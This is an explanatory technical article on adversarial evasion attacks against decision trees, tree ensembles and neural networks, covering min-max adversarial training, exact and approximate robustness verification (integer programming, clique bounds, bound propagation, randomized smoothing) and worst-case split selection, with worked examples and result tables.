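# Adversarial training of decision trees compared with neural networks: robustness, accuracy and model size

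## Decision trees, evasion attacks and adversarial training

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of simple tests, each on one feature, until it reaches a label. Banks, hospitals and network defenders use trees, and larger models that combine many trees, on tabular data, meaning rows of measurements such as the amount of a payment or the length of a web address. Neural networks, which pass an input through layers of weighted sums, dominate on images, sound and text. An attacker can often make either kind of model give a wrong answer by changing the input very slightly. Adversarial training means fitting a model so that such changes do less damage. Most methods for it were developed for neural networks and work by following a gradient. Trees have no useful gradient, so they need different methods.

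### How trees and ensembles classify

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold. Inputs below the threshold go left and the rest go right, until they reach a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each comparison is called a *split*, and a tree with only one split is a *decision stump*. For example, a bank's fraud tree might have three splits. The root separates payments above 900 euros from the rest. Large payments then go to a split on the age of the account, and small ones go to a split on the number of payments in the past hour. A clerk can explain why the tree flagged a payment (over 900 euros, account younger than 30 days) and can also check the whole tree, because it has only four leaves.

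*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual greedy method of growing a tree. At each node, the algorithm tries splits on different features and thresholds, scores how cleanly each one separates the labels, keeps the best and repeats the process on the two resulting groups. A common score is the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p$ belongs to class 1, it equals $1-p^2-(1-p)^2$, which is zero when all labels are the same and 0.5 when the two classes are evenly mixed. The algorithm chooses the split with the lowest average impurity across the two groups, weighted by their size.

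A *tree ensemble* combines many trees. A random forest grows them independently, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their outputs. Boosting, for which XGBoost is widely used software, grows them one after another, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write both kinds of ensemble as a sum, $f(x)=T_1(x)+\dots+T_K(x)$. Each tree contributes the number in the leaf that $x$ reaches, and the label depends on whether the total exceeds a threshold, commonly zero.

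An ensemble is unreadable because its prediction sums the outputs of many trees. With ten trees of eight leaves each, a prediction depends on one of up to $8^{10}$ combinations of leaves, about a billion, though many are impossible because their thresholds on the same feature contradict one another. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) attribute the loss of readability to the number of decision regions, which grows exponentially with the number of trees.

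Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved theorems that formalize this folklore in terms of how hard it is to compute an explanation. One such computation is checking whether a given set of features fixes the prediction whatever the other features do. This is easy for a single tree, because one can follow every branch that agrees with the fixed features and check whether all the leaves reached have the same label. For an ensemble the problem is coNP-complete, so under standard assumptions no efficient general method exists. It stays intractable even when every tree has constant size, so shrinking the trees in a large ensemble does not, in general, make it interpretable. The problem does become tractable when the ensemble has few enough trees.

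Their notion of interpretability is computational, though. A single tree with ten thousand leaves passes their test even though nobody can read it, so a model people can read needs few trees and few splits. They also study how to find the smallest number of features whose change would flip a prediction, which matters to attackers as much as to analysts. This problem, too, is easy for one tree and NP-complete for an ensemble.

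### Evasion attacks and threat models

An *evasion attack* is a change to an input, made after training, that causes the model to misclassify it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004; in 2013 two groups independently found that gradients can be used to find such changes efficiently for neural networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), from one of those groups, describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. A *threat model* in this sense states which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, the attacker knows everything about the model in a white-box attack, but can at most submit inputs and see the outputs in a black-box attack. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they allow a model to be tested against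 the worst case.

The attacker's capability depends on the application. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker cannot feasibly remove content and where adding content may shift several features together. Most research on robust trees and networks makes the simpler assumption that the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the list of features, and that its size may not exceed a *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$. Under the *ℓ∞ norm*, that size is the largest change to any single feature, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. Every feature may therefore change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, and the altered input can lie anywhere in a box with sides of length $2\varepsilon$ centred on the original. Other norms count the features changed (ℓ0), add up the sizes of the changes (ℓ1) or measure straight-line distance (ℓ2). The box suits trees particularly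 well because each split tests one feature, so only a change in that feature can move an input across the split.

The size of the change that $\varepsilon$ allows depends on how the features are scaled. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 allows a change of nearly a third of the range. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, standardise their features, so the same value allows a change of 0.3 standard deviations.

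Three accuracies follow. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker is free to change nothing. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which someone has proved that no change within the budget succeeds. An attack that fails may simply be a weak attack, so

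$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any one attack}.$$

For networks there is usually a gap between the two ends. For many tree models an exact solver can close it.

### The min-max objective and how networks approximate it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

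$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts (the weights of a network, or the splits and leaf values of a tree), and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction for $x$ departs from the true label $y$. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss small. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the maximum. If the inner maximum is small at some input, no permitted change can fool the model there. An approximation that falls below the true maximum doesn't give this guarantee and makes the model look safer than it is.

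For a network, the loss changes smoothly with the input almost everywhere, and its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) starts from a random point in the box around $x$ and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Each feature moves up or down by a small amount $\alpha$, according to the sign of its derivative, and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the box if it falls outside. (The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$.) The trainer then updates the weights on the altered inputs with their correct labels and moves on to the next batch. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, so every update required seven extra gradient computations.

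No theorem guarantees that PGD finds the maximum, so the case for it is empirical. Runs from 100,000 random starts around each of five test images ended with tightly clustered losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the outer step also lacks a full guarantee, because the theorem behind it requires continuously differentiable functions and their networks are not quite continuously differentiable.

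Adversarial training with PGD still made networks more robust. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, and its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Its accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, and a still stronger attack might lower it further. CIFAR-10 was much harder. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%.

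### Why a tree gives no gradient to follow

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and returns a constant in each, so its output changes only at the thresholds between boxes. Its gradient is therefore zero inside every box and undefined at the thresholds where the output jumps. Summing many trees makes the boxes smaller and more numerous, but the gradient is still zero inside each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so when the gradient is zero it doesn't move from its starting point.

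*Soft Learning* (2026) contains a theorem of "partial adversarial immunity" for piecewise-constant classifiers such as decision trees, but the theorem does not establish that they are safe from evasion attacks. It covers only white-box gradient attacks and assumes that the altered input stays in its original cell, where the prediction is constant. An attack has to move the input out of that cell to change the prediction.

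Rajhans and Khawarev measured how large this illusion of robustness can be. They attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing addresses and averaged its accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the model's output, the average was 0.980, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 0.981. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, it was 0.362. ZOO was allowed more queries (980 per budget against 150), and in a separate test, giving it ten times as many steps did not help. These are single runs on 300 test inputs, so the third decimal is not reliable, but a gap of 0.6 is hard to attribute to noise.

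Training decision trees adversarially, like attacking them, cannot rely on a gradient. Researchers instead identify and count the training points that an attacker could push across each candidate split, which is possible because a tree has finitely many thresholds.

### Six points and two splits

For example, suppose the data has a single feature, with class 0 at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 and class 1 at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The model is a stump that predicts class 0 below its threshold and class 1 above it.

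An ordinary tree-growing algorithm puts the split at 0.50, where both sides are pure and the Gini impurity is zero. All six points come out right. Under attack, however, the point at 0.45 can move to 0.55 and the point at 0.55 can move to 0.45, so only four of six survive. (PGD would miss this completely: the derivative is zero at all six points, none of them moves, and the apparent score stays at six.)

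If the split is at 0.34 instead, the point at 0.45 falls on the wrong side and the weighted impurity rises to 0.25, so ordinary training would not choose this split. But an attack can move the point at 0.20 no higher than 0.30 and the point at 0.55 no lower than 0.45, so neither crosses the split. The stump classifies five of the six points correctly with or without an attack. With errors as the loss, the min-max objective is lower at 0.34 because the stump makes one error in the worst case instead of two, although it makes one more error on clean data.

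| Split | Clean | Both classes can move | Only class 1 can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.34 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The last column uses a threat model that Vos and Verwer argue for in security, where a spammer wants to pass as a legitimate sender but a legitimate sender does not want to look like spam. Under this model, the split at 0.34 loses its advantage and the split at 0.50 is better. The better split also depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker alters only a fraction $q$ of inputs, with both classes exposed, the split at 0.50 has an expected accuracy of $1-q/3$, which is above five sixths when $q$ is below one half. Vos and Verwer included a parameter of this kind in their training algorithm.

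No classifier can get all six points right under attack. The points at 0.45 and 0.55 are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the attacker can move both to 0.50, where any classifier must mislabel one of them. With $\varepsilon=0.04$ this conflict disappears, and the split at 0.50 classifies every point correctly with or without an attack. In two dimensions, the trade-off between clean and worst-case accuracy can be much larger. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points in which one split has 80% clean accuracy but 0% in the worst case, while another has 70% in both.

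*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs whose prediction no permitted change can alter. Read literally, this gives the split at 0.34 in the example a score of six out of six, even though it misclassifies the point at 0.45, because no permitted change alters that wrong prediction. Robust accuracy must count only inputs whose prediction is correct and stays the same under every permitted change.

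### Counting model size

The *model size* of a tree is its number of splits or leaves (a binary tree has one more leaf than splits). For an ensemble, it also includes the number of trees. Many papers give only the maximum depth $d$, which allows up to $2^d$ leaves per tree. The size of a network is its number of parameters (weights and offsets).

The phishing models of Rajhans and Khawarev show why parameter counts and split counts are not directly comparable. Their network has 48 inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, or roughly 5,200 parameters. Their XGBoost model has 200 trees of depth at most 6, so it has up to 12,600 splits and 12,800 leaves. With a feature and a threshold for each split and a value for each leaf, the ensemble may store about 38,000 numbers, which makes it larger than the network. Yet the ensemble needs at most 1,200 comparisons per prediction, while the network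 uses every parameter for every input. A split also affects only the inputs that reach it, whereas changing a single network weight can shift predictions across the whole input space. Neither count measures legibility, since a person can check a rule made of five splits but can't interpret five network parameters in isolation.

Model size also affects robustness differently in neural networks and decision trees. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD attacks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Larger networks could fit the attacked data. Gerlach and colleagues studied ordinary random forests and searched for the attack budget that reduces a forest's accuracy by about a tenth. On the larger or more complex datasets, that budget seemed to shrink as the trees got deeper, while the number of trees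 made little difference once there were enough. These findings do not conflict, because the networks were adversarially trained and the forests were not, but a rule about size that holds for networks may not hold for trees.

### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about robust trees and networks rest on theorems, exact computation, controlled experiments, or tests with realistic attackers. A theorem holds in every case that meets its conditions, though real data may not meet them. The argument about 0.45 and 0.55, for example, applies to both trees and networks. Exact computation finds the smallest harmful change to each test input, or proves that none exists within the budget, but the result holds only for the trained model and inputs tested. It can also be slow, since Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input to which an ensemble gives a chosen label is NP-complete.

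Controlled experiments, which compare training methods on the same data under the same budget, are the only way to learn which method does better in practice. When they measure robust accuracy with an attack, the result is only as reliable as the attack, as the phishing model's figures of 0.980 and 0.362 show.

Tests with realistic attackers do not confine changes to a box of side $2\varepsilon$. NIST describes a case study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. A crop can change many pixels by much more than any $\varepsilon$ in the experiments above, so high certified accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm would not guarantee robustness to it.

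## Measuring robustness: attacks and proofs for trees and for networks

For an input $x$ that a model classifies correctly, let $r^*$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it:

$$r^*=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

The input counts towards robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ if $r^*$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A successful attack gives an upper bound on $r^*$, since the smallest harmful change can't be larger than the one it found. A failed attack gives no lower bound, so counting an input as robust because an attack on it failed can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

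A proof gives a lower bound on $r^*$: a radius within which no harmful change exists. Certified accuracy can only underestimate, because it leaves out robust inputs for which the proof fails. Only an exact method is sure to close the gap. (Repeating an exact yes-or-no test at different budgets, halving the interval each time, also gives $r^*$ itself.)

### One tree: checking the leaves within reach

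Robustness is easy to compute exactly for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, bounded by the thresholds on the path to that leaf. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance from $x$ to a box is the largest gap along any one feature, and $r^*$ is the smallest such distance among the leaves with a different label.

If we scale the features of the fraud tree from the previous section so that 1 stands for 2,000 euros, 100 days and 10 payments, the thresholds are 0.45 (900 euros), 0.30 (30 days) and, say, 0.50 (five payments in the past hour). A payment of 1,000 euros from a ten-day-old account with two payments in the past hour lies at (0.50, 0.10, 0.20), and the tree flags it. Two leaves let payments through. The payment would reach the leaf for large payments from older accounts if the age rose by 0.20. It would reach the leaf for small payments from accounts with few recent payments if only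 the amount fell, by 0.05. So $r^*$ is 0.05, and the fraudster can evade the tree by asking for 100 euros less.

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the check starts at the root with the whole box around $x$. Whenever a threshold cuts the box, the check follows both branches, keeping for each only the part of the box on that side of the threshold. If every leaf reached has the correct label, the input is robust. The check visits each node at most once. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, a companion to their paper on training robust trees, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give a version that finds $r^*$ in time proportional to the number of nodes, regardless of the number of features.

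### Why many trees are hard

The obvious extension to an ensemble, adding up the worst reachable leaf value in each tree, can make a robust input look vulnerable because no single perturbed input may reach all of those leaves. Suppose there is one feature, an input at 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, and that a positive total means class 1. One stump contributes −1 below 0.4 and +2 otherwise. Another contributes +2 below 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The total at 0.5 is 4. The attacker can reach either stump's −1 leaf, and adding the two gives −2. But reaching both at once would require a number that is below 0.4 and at least 0.6. The lowest total the attacker can obtain is 1, so the input is robust.

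Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use this sum as a cheap bound for boosted trees. If it stays on the right side of zero, the input is certainly robust; if it doesn't, the input may be either. (For ensembles made only of stumps they have an efficient exact method.)

The NP-completeness result of Kantchelian and colleagues makes an efficient exact method for all ensembles very unlikely. Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree with three splits, one per variable, and a feature above 0.5 means its variable is true. With $m$ clauses, the leaf that an input reaches when the clause is false has the value $-m$, and the other leaves have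 the value +1. If the input satisfies every clause, the total is $m$. If any clause fails, the total is at most $-m+(m-1)=-1$. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. Each of these trees has only four leaves, so making the trees small doesn't remove the difficulty.

Exact verification of a tree ensemble is hard only when it has both many trees and many features. Chen and colleagues show that verifying $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each, over $d$ features, takes time of order $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. For a hundred trees of eight leaves, the second expression is about 2.6 million with two features and about $10^{32}$ with ten. MNIST images have 784 features.

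### An exact answer by integer programming

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ensembles that people train may be easier to handle. Kantchelian and colleagues express the search for $r^*$ as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can then work on it.

The program has three kinds of variable. A binary variable $p$ for each distinct test "feature $k$ is below threshold $\tau$" equals 1 when the altered input passes that test. A variable $l_i$ for each leaf equals 1 when the altered input reaches the leaf. A single variable $b$ stands for the distance moved. Writing $v_i$ for the value in leaf $i$, and assuming that the original total is positive, the program is

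$$\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & b\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & p_{k,1}\le p_{k,2}\le\dots\le p_{k,m_k} && \text{for each feature } k,\\
& \textstyle\sum_{i\in T} l_i=1 && \text{for each tree } T,\\
& \textstyle\sum_{i\in \mathrm{true}(s)} l_i\;\le\; p_s\;\le\; 1-\sum_{i\in \mathrm{false}(s)} l_i && \text{for each split } s,\\
& \textstyle\sum_i v_i\,l_i\le 0, &&\\
& D_k(p)\le b && \text{for each feature } k.
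\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints sorts the thresholds on a feature in ascending order, because a number below 0.4 is also below 0.6. The second allows one active leaf per tree. The third lets a leaf on the "true" side of a split be active only if the test holds, and a leaf on the "false" side only if it fails. The fourth requires the prediction to flip. In the last line, $D_k$ is the distance that feature $k$ must move. Test results don't change between neighbouring thresholds, so $D_k$ can take only $m_k+1$ values, all known in advance, and can be written as a weighted sum of the $p$ variables plus a constant.

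In the two-stump example, let $p_1$ mean "below 0.4" and $p_2$ "below 0.6". The distance is $0.1\,p_1+0.1\,(1-p_2)$. Substituting the leaf values turns the misclassification constraint into $1-3p_1+3p_2\le 0$, which only $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$ satisfy. The ordering constraint $p_1\le p_2$ forbids that pair, so the program has no solution. With an exact method, this infeasibility proves that no adversarial example exists, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out.

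Kantchelian and colleagues require only the $p$ variables to be integers, because the constraints then force every $l$ to be 0 or 1. This gives the solver fewer variables to branch on. Changing the objective adapts the formulation to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and extra constraints can express dependencies between features, for instance that exactly one of several binary features must be on.

The program grows linearly with the size of the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened one boosted model of 1,000 trees against attack, and the solver had not finished on it after a day on a six-core machine. For that model they reported the best evasion found within an hour, which is only an upper bound on $r^*$. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore allows three outcomes for each input: an adversarial example, a proof that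 there is none, or a timeout. Counting timeouts as robust gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and counting them as failures gives a lower one.

### Proofs from compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues get a faster lower bound by dealing directly with the conflict between the two stumps. They draw a graph with one node for every leaf that the attacker can reach within $\varepsilon$, and join two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap. Each possible output of the ensemble then corresponds to a *clique*, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another, with one leaf from each tree.

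Checking pairs is enough because boxes that all overlap in pairs also have a point in common, which is not always true of other shapes, such as discs. Along each feature, the boxes are intervals. If every pair of intervals overlaps, the largest left end lies below all the right ends, so all the intervals share a stretch.

Listing every clique would again take exponential time. Chen and colleagues instead divide the trees into small groups, typically of two to four, and list the compatible combinations within each group. The overlap of compatible boxes is also a box, so each combination can serve as a single leaf of a larger merged tree. Adding up the worst value from each merged tree gives a valid bound that is tighter than the sum over the original trees. Merging the two stumps leaves three combinations, with totals of 1, 4 and 1, which proves the input robust. Further merging can tighten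 the bound, which becomes exact if all the trees end up in one group. The bound is valid at every level, so one can stop at any point. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents Veritas, a heuristic search over the same graph, which is faster than the MILP.

Chen and colleagues tested 18 boosted ensembles, one ordinary and one robustly trained for each of nine datasets. The average radius they could prove was between 66% and 100% of the exact average. For a robustly trained MNIST model, they certified 78% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.2$. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP. Dropping the whole-number requirement from the MILP also gives a lower bound, but a poor one. On the same model, this bound averaged 0.019, compared with an exact value of 0.264, and computing it saved little time.

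### Attacks that move from leaf to leaf

Upper bounds on $r^*$ have improved in a similar way. Attacks that use only the predicted label usually start from a misclassified input and move in small steps along the decision boundary towards the original. The boundary of a tree ensemble has many right-angled corners where every small step leads away from the original, so these attacks get stuck.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe each input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Their attack starts from a misclassified input and considers the lists that differ from the current one in a single tree. It discards those that no input can produce or that restore the correct label, and moves to the one closest to the original input. Only trees whose thresholds currently keep the altered input away from the original can offer an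 improvement, so the attack skips the rest. On an MNIST model this left about 370 candidates per step, and the attack took about 160 steps. The attack stops when no candidate is closer to the original than the current list. This can be a local optimum, so Zhang and colleagues begin from 20 random starting points.

They tested the attack on the ensembles that Chen and colleagues had verified, so the same models have both upper and lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. The figures below are for robustly trained ensembles. Each radius is an average divided by the exact average from the same paper, and times are per input. For more than two classes, the number of trees is per class.

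| Dataset | Trees | Proved radius ÷ exact | Attack radius ÷ exact | Proof time | Attack time | Exact MILP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.006 s | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 80 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 4.8 s | 0.05 s | 5 min |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 12.6 s | 0.23 s | 10 min |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 200 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 18 s | 0.41 s | 41 min |
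| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.4 s | 0.05 s | 59 min |

The exact averages for the larger models come from smaller samples of test inputs, so the ratios are approximate. Even so, $r^*$ usually lies in a fairly narrow interval that takes seconds to compute. For a small ensemble like the diabetes model, computing $r^*$ exactly is practical, so bounds are unnecessary.

### Exact checking of ensembles in 2025

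Gerlach and colleagues ran the Kantchelian MILP in SCIP, an open-source solver, on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. Solving time rose exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the computation between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Boosted ensembles were easier to verify than forests, often by about a factor of ten. But the tuned models also differed in size, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from boosting itself.

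Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, studied the related problem of finding glitches anywhere in the input space, rather than only near a given input. A glitch is a sudden reversal in a model's output as one feature rises, as when a university's model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but an MILP based on the Kantchelian encoding handled most cases within about an hour and a half, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8. On one ensemble, the MILP solver Gurobi took 0.78 seconds on average, while Z3, which checks logical formulas, took 1,149 seconds. These timings don't carry over directly to robustness, but they suggest that exact methods can often handle ensembles of practical size.

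### Why networks are harder to verify

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. For a fixed set of "on" units, the output is a linear function of the input, so an MILP with one binary variable per unit can describe the network exactly. Verification is NP-complete here too, but networks have no easy case comparable to the single tree. A tree with $n$ leaves has $n$ regions to check, whereas a network with $N$ units can have up to $2^N$ on-off patterns. Even the previous section's small phishing network has up to about $8\times10^{28}$ patterns from its 96 hidden units. A small $\varepsilon$ fixes the state of many units, which is why exact solvers work on small networks. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues still described exact verification as generally possible for tree models but not for state-of-the-art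 networks.

*Bound propagation* is fast but inexact. It turns the box around $x$ into a range for each unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute ranges for the second, and continues to the output. In its simplest form this takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical even for large networks, but the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units both copy a feature lying between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.05. The output is always 0.05, but its computed range extends down to 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.15. Adding up the worst leaves of the two stumps makes the same mistake, which is to let each part of the model receive a different input. Better versions track each unit as a linear function of the input, which fixes this example, but approximation errors still accumulate over the layers. Splitting an uncertain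 unit into an "on" case and an "off" case tightens the bound, but each further split can double the number of cases.

*Randomised smoothing* treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. If one class has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, no change of ℓ2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the smoothed prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The method works for any network fast enough to run thousands of times per input. However, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and it holds only with high probability because $p$ is estimated from samples.

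Randomized smoothing also works poorly for the ℓ∞ norm, and Andriushchenko and Hein in 2019 called tight certificates for norms other than ℓ2 an open question. The corners of a box of half-width $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions lie at a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from its centre, which is 8.4 for MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.3$. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about $3.8\,\sigma$. Covering the box would therefore take a $\sigma$ of about 2.2, and because pixels run only from 0 to 1, that much noise would obscure almost all of the digit.

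### What a loose bound does to a comparison

Inexact methods misestimate robustness by different factors on different models, even when both models are tree ensembles, so they can distort comparisons and rankings. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report an exact average radius of 0.014 for an ordinary boosted ensemble and 0.270 for a robustly trained one, a 19-fold gain. The gain is tenfold when measured with their own attack and 2.6-fold with SignOPT, an attack that uses only the predicted label. SignOPT greatly understates the benefit of robust training because it overestimates the radius of the ordinary ensemble by a factor of about 14 and that of the robust one by less than two.

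Comparisons usually use an exact robust accuracy for the tree but only an interval for the network, from its certified accuracy to its accuracy under attack. The network is more robust if its certified accuracy is above the tree's robust accuracy, and the tree is more robust if the network's accuracy under attack is below that figure. If the tree's figure falls inside the interval, the data don't show which is more robust. Comparing certified accuracies alone then favours the tree, since the network may be more robust than anyone can prove, while comparing the network's accuracy under attack with the tree's exact figure favours the network.

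Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison on the digits 2 and 6 has the second bias. They computed exact radii for the boosted trees and the random forest but could only attack their three-layer network by gradient descent, and the trees came out as the least robust models under every norm. A weak attack on the network could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it, because a shallow network of two "max-out" units, simple enough for the exact solver, had radii very similar to those of the deeper one. None of these models was trained for robustness, so the ranking doesn't apply to trees that are.

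## Training single trees and forests on worst-case splits

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm chooses the threshold that best separates the labels, even if a small change would push some training points across it. Most robust methods keep this greedy procedure but score each candidate threshold by how well it separates the labels after an attacker has moved the points within reach to make the split as bad as possible. They then choose the threshold with the best score, which is called a *worst-case split*. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the worst attack and in whether they account for the fact that a later split can undo the protection of an earlier one.

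### The attacker's best reply to a split

Suppose a node holds $N_0$ points of class 0 and $N_1$ of class 1, and the algorithm is testing a threshold on one feature. Only points within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on that feature can change sides. If there are $m$ such points, they can be divided between the two sides in $2^m$ ways. The algorithm has to find the worst division for every threshold on every feature, so it can't try them all.

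Chen and colleagues found a rule that leads almost directly to the worst distribution. They score splits by Gini impurity or by *information gain*, the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that a split removes. Let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the numbers of points of each class on the left. They proved that if

$$\frac{n_0}{N_0}<\frac{n_1}{N_1},$$

moving a class 0 point from right to left makes the split worse, provided the move doesn't push the first share past the second. The attacker therefore tries to make the two shares equal. If 40% of each class goes left, both sides have the same mix of labels as the whole node, and the split has achieved nothing.

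For each possible number of movable class 0 points on the left, the algorithm computes how many class 1 points would bring the shares closest together and keeps the best combination. Each split takes time of order $fn^2$ for $n$ points and $f$ features. Because the counts are whole numbers, the closest shares don't always give the worst score, so the result can be slightly too favourable.

In the six-point example from the first section (class 0 at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, class 1 at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, $\varepsilon=0.1$), a threshold of 0.50 has two points within reach, at 0.45 and 0.55. The attacker brings the shares closest together by swapping them. Each side then has two points of one class and one of the other, and the Gini impurity rises from 0 to 0.444. At 0.34 no point is within reach, so the impurity is 0.25 with or without an attack, and the robust rule prefers this split. Information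 gain gives the same ranking: the gain at 0.50 falls from 1 bit to 0.08, while at 0.34 it stays at 0.46. (Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.35 scores the same, and so does any between 0.65 and 0.70. Chen and colleagues try only the midpoints between neighbouring training points, so their algorithm would choose 0.325 or 0.675.)

Scoring splits by their worst case also rules out some that an ordinary algorithm would add later. After the split at 0.34, the right-hand group has one class 0 point, at 0.45, and three class 1 points, with an impurity of 0.375. An ordinary algorithm would add a threshold at 0.50 and classify every training point correctly. But the attacker can push both middle points to the right of 0.50. That leaves the left side empty and the impurity at 0.375, so the split does not improve the worst-case score.

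Chen and colleagues tested single trees on three small datasets. The table gives clean accuracy and the average $r^*$, the smallest change to an input that makes the tree misclassify it. They computed $r^*$ exactly for test inputs that the tree classified correctly.

| Dataset | ε | Depth | Clean accuracy: ordinary, robust | Average $r^*$: ordinary, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 5 | 94.2%, 94.8% | 0.173, 0.463 |
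| Diabetes | 0.2 | 5 | 74.7%, 68.8% | 0.060, 0.203 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.2 | 4 | 92.9%, 98.6% | 0.096, 0.358 |

The radii roughly tripled. The changes in clean accuracy are harder to interpret because the test sets are small. The loss on diabetes is nine inputs out of 154, and the gain on ionosphere is four out of 70. Chen and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy can improve because robust scores favour thresholds in gaps between the points, and such thresholds also protect against random noise in the training data.

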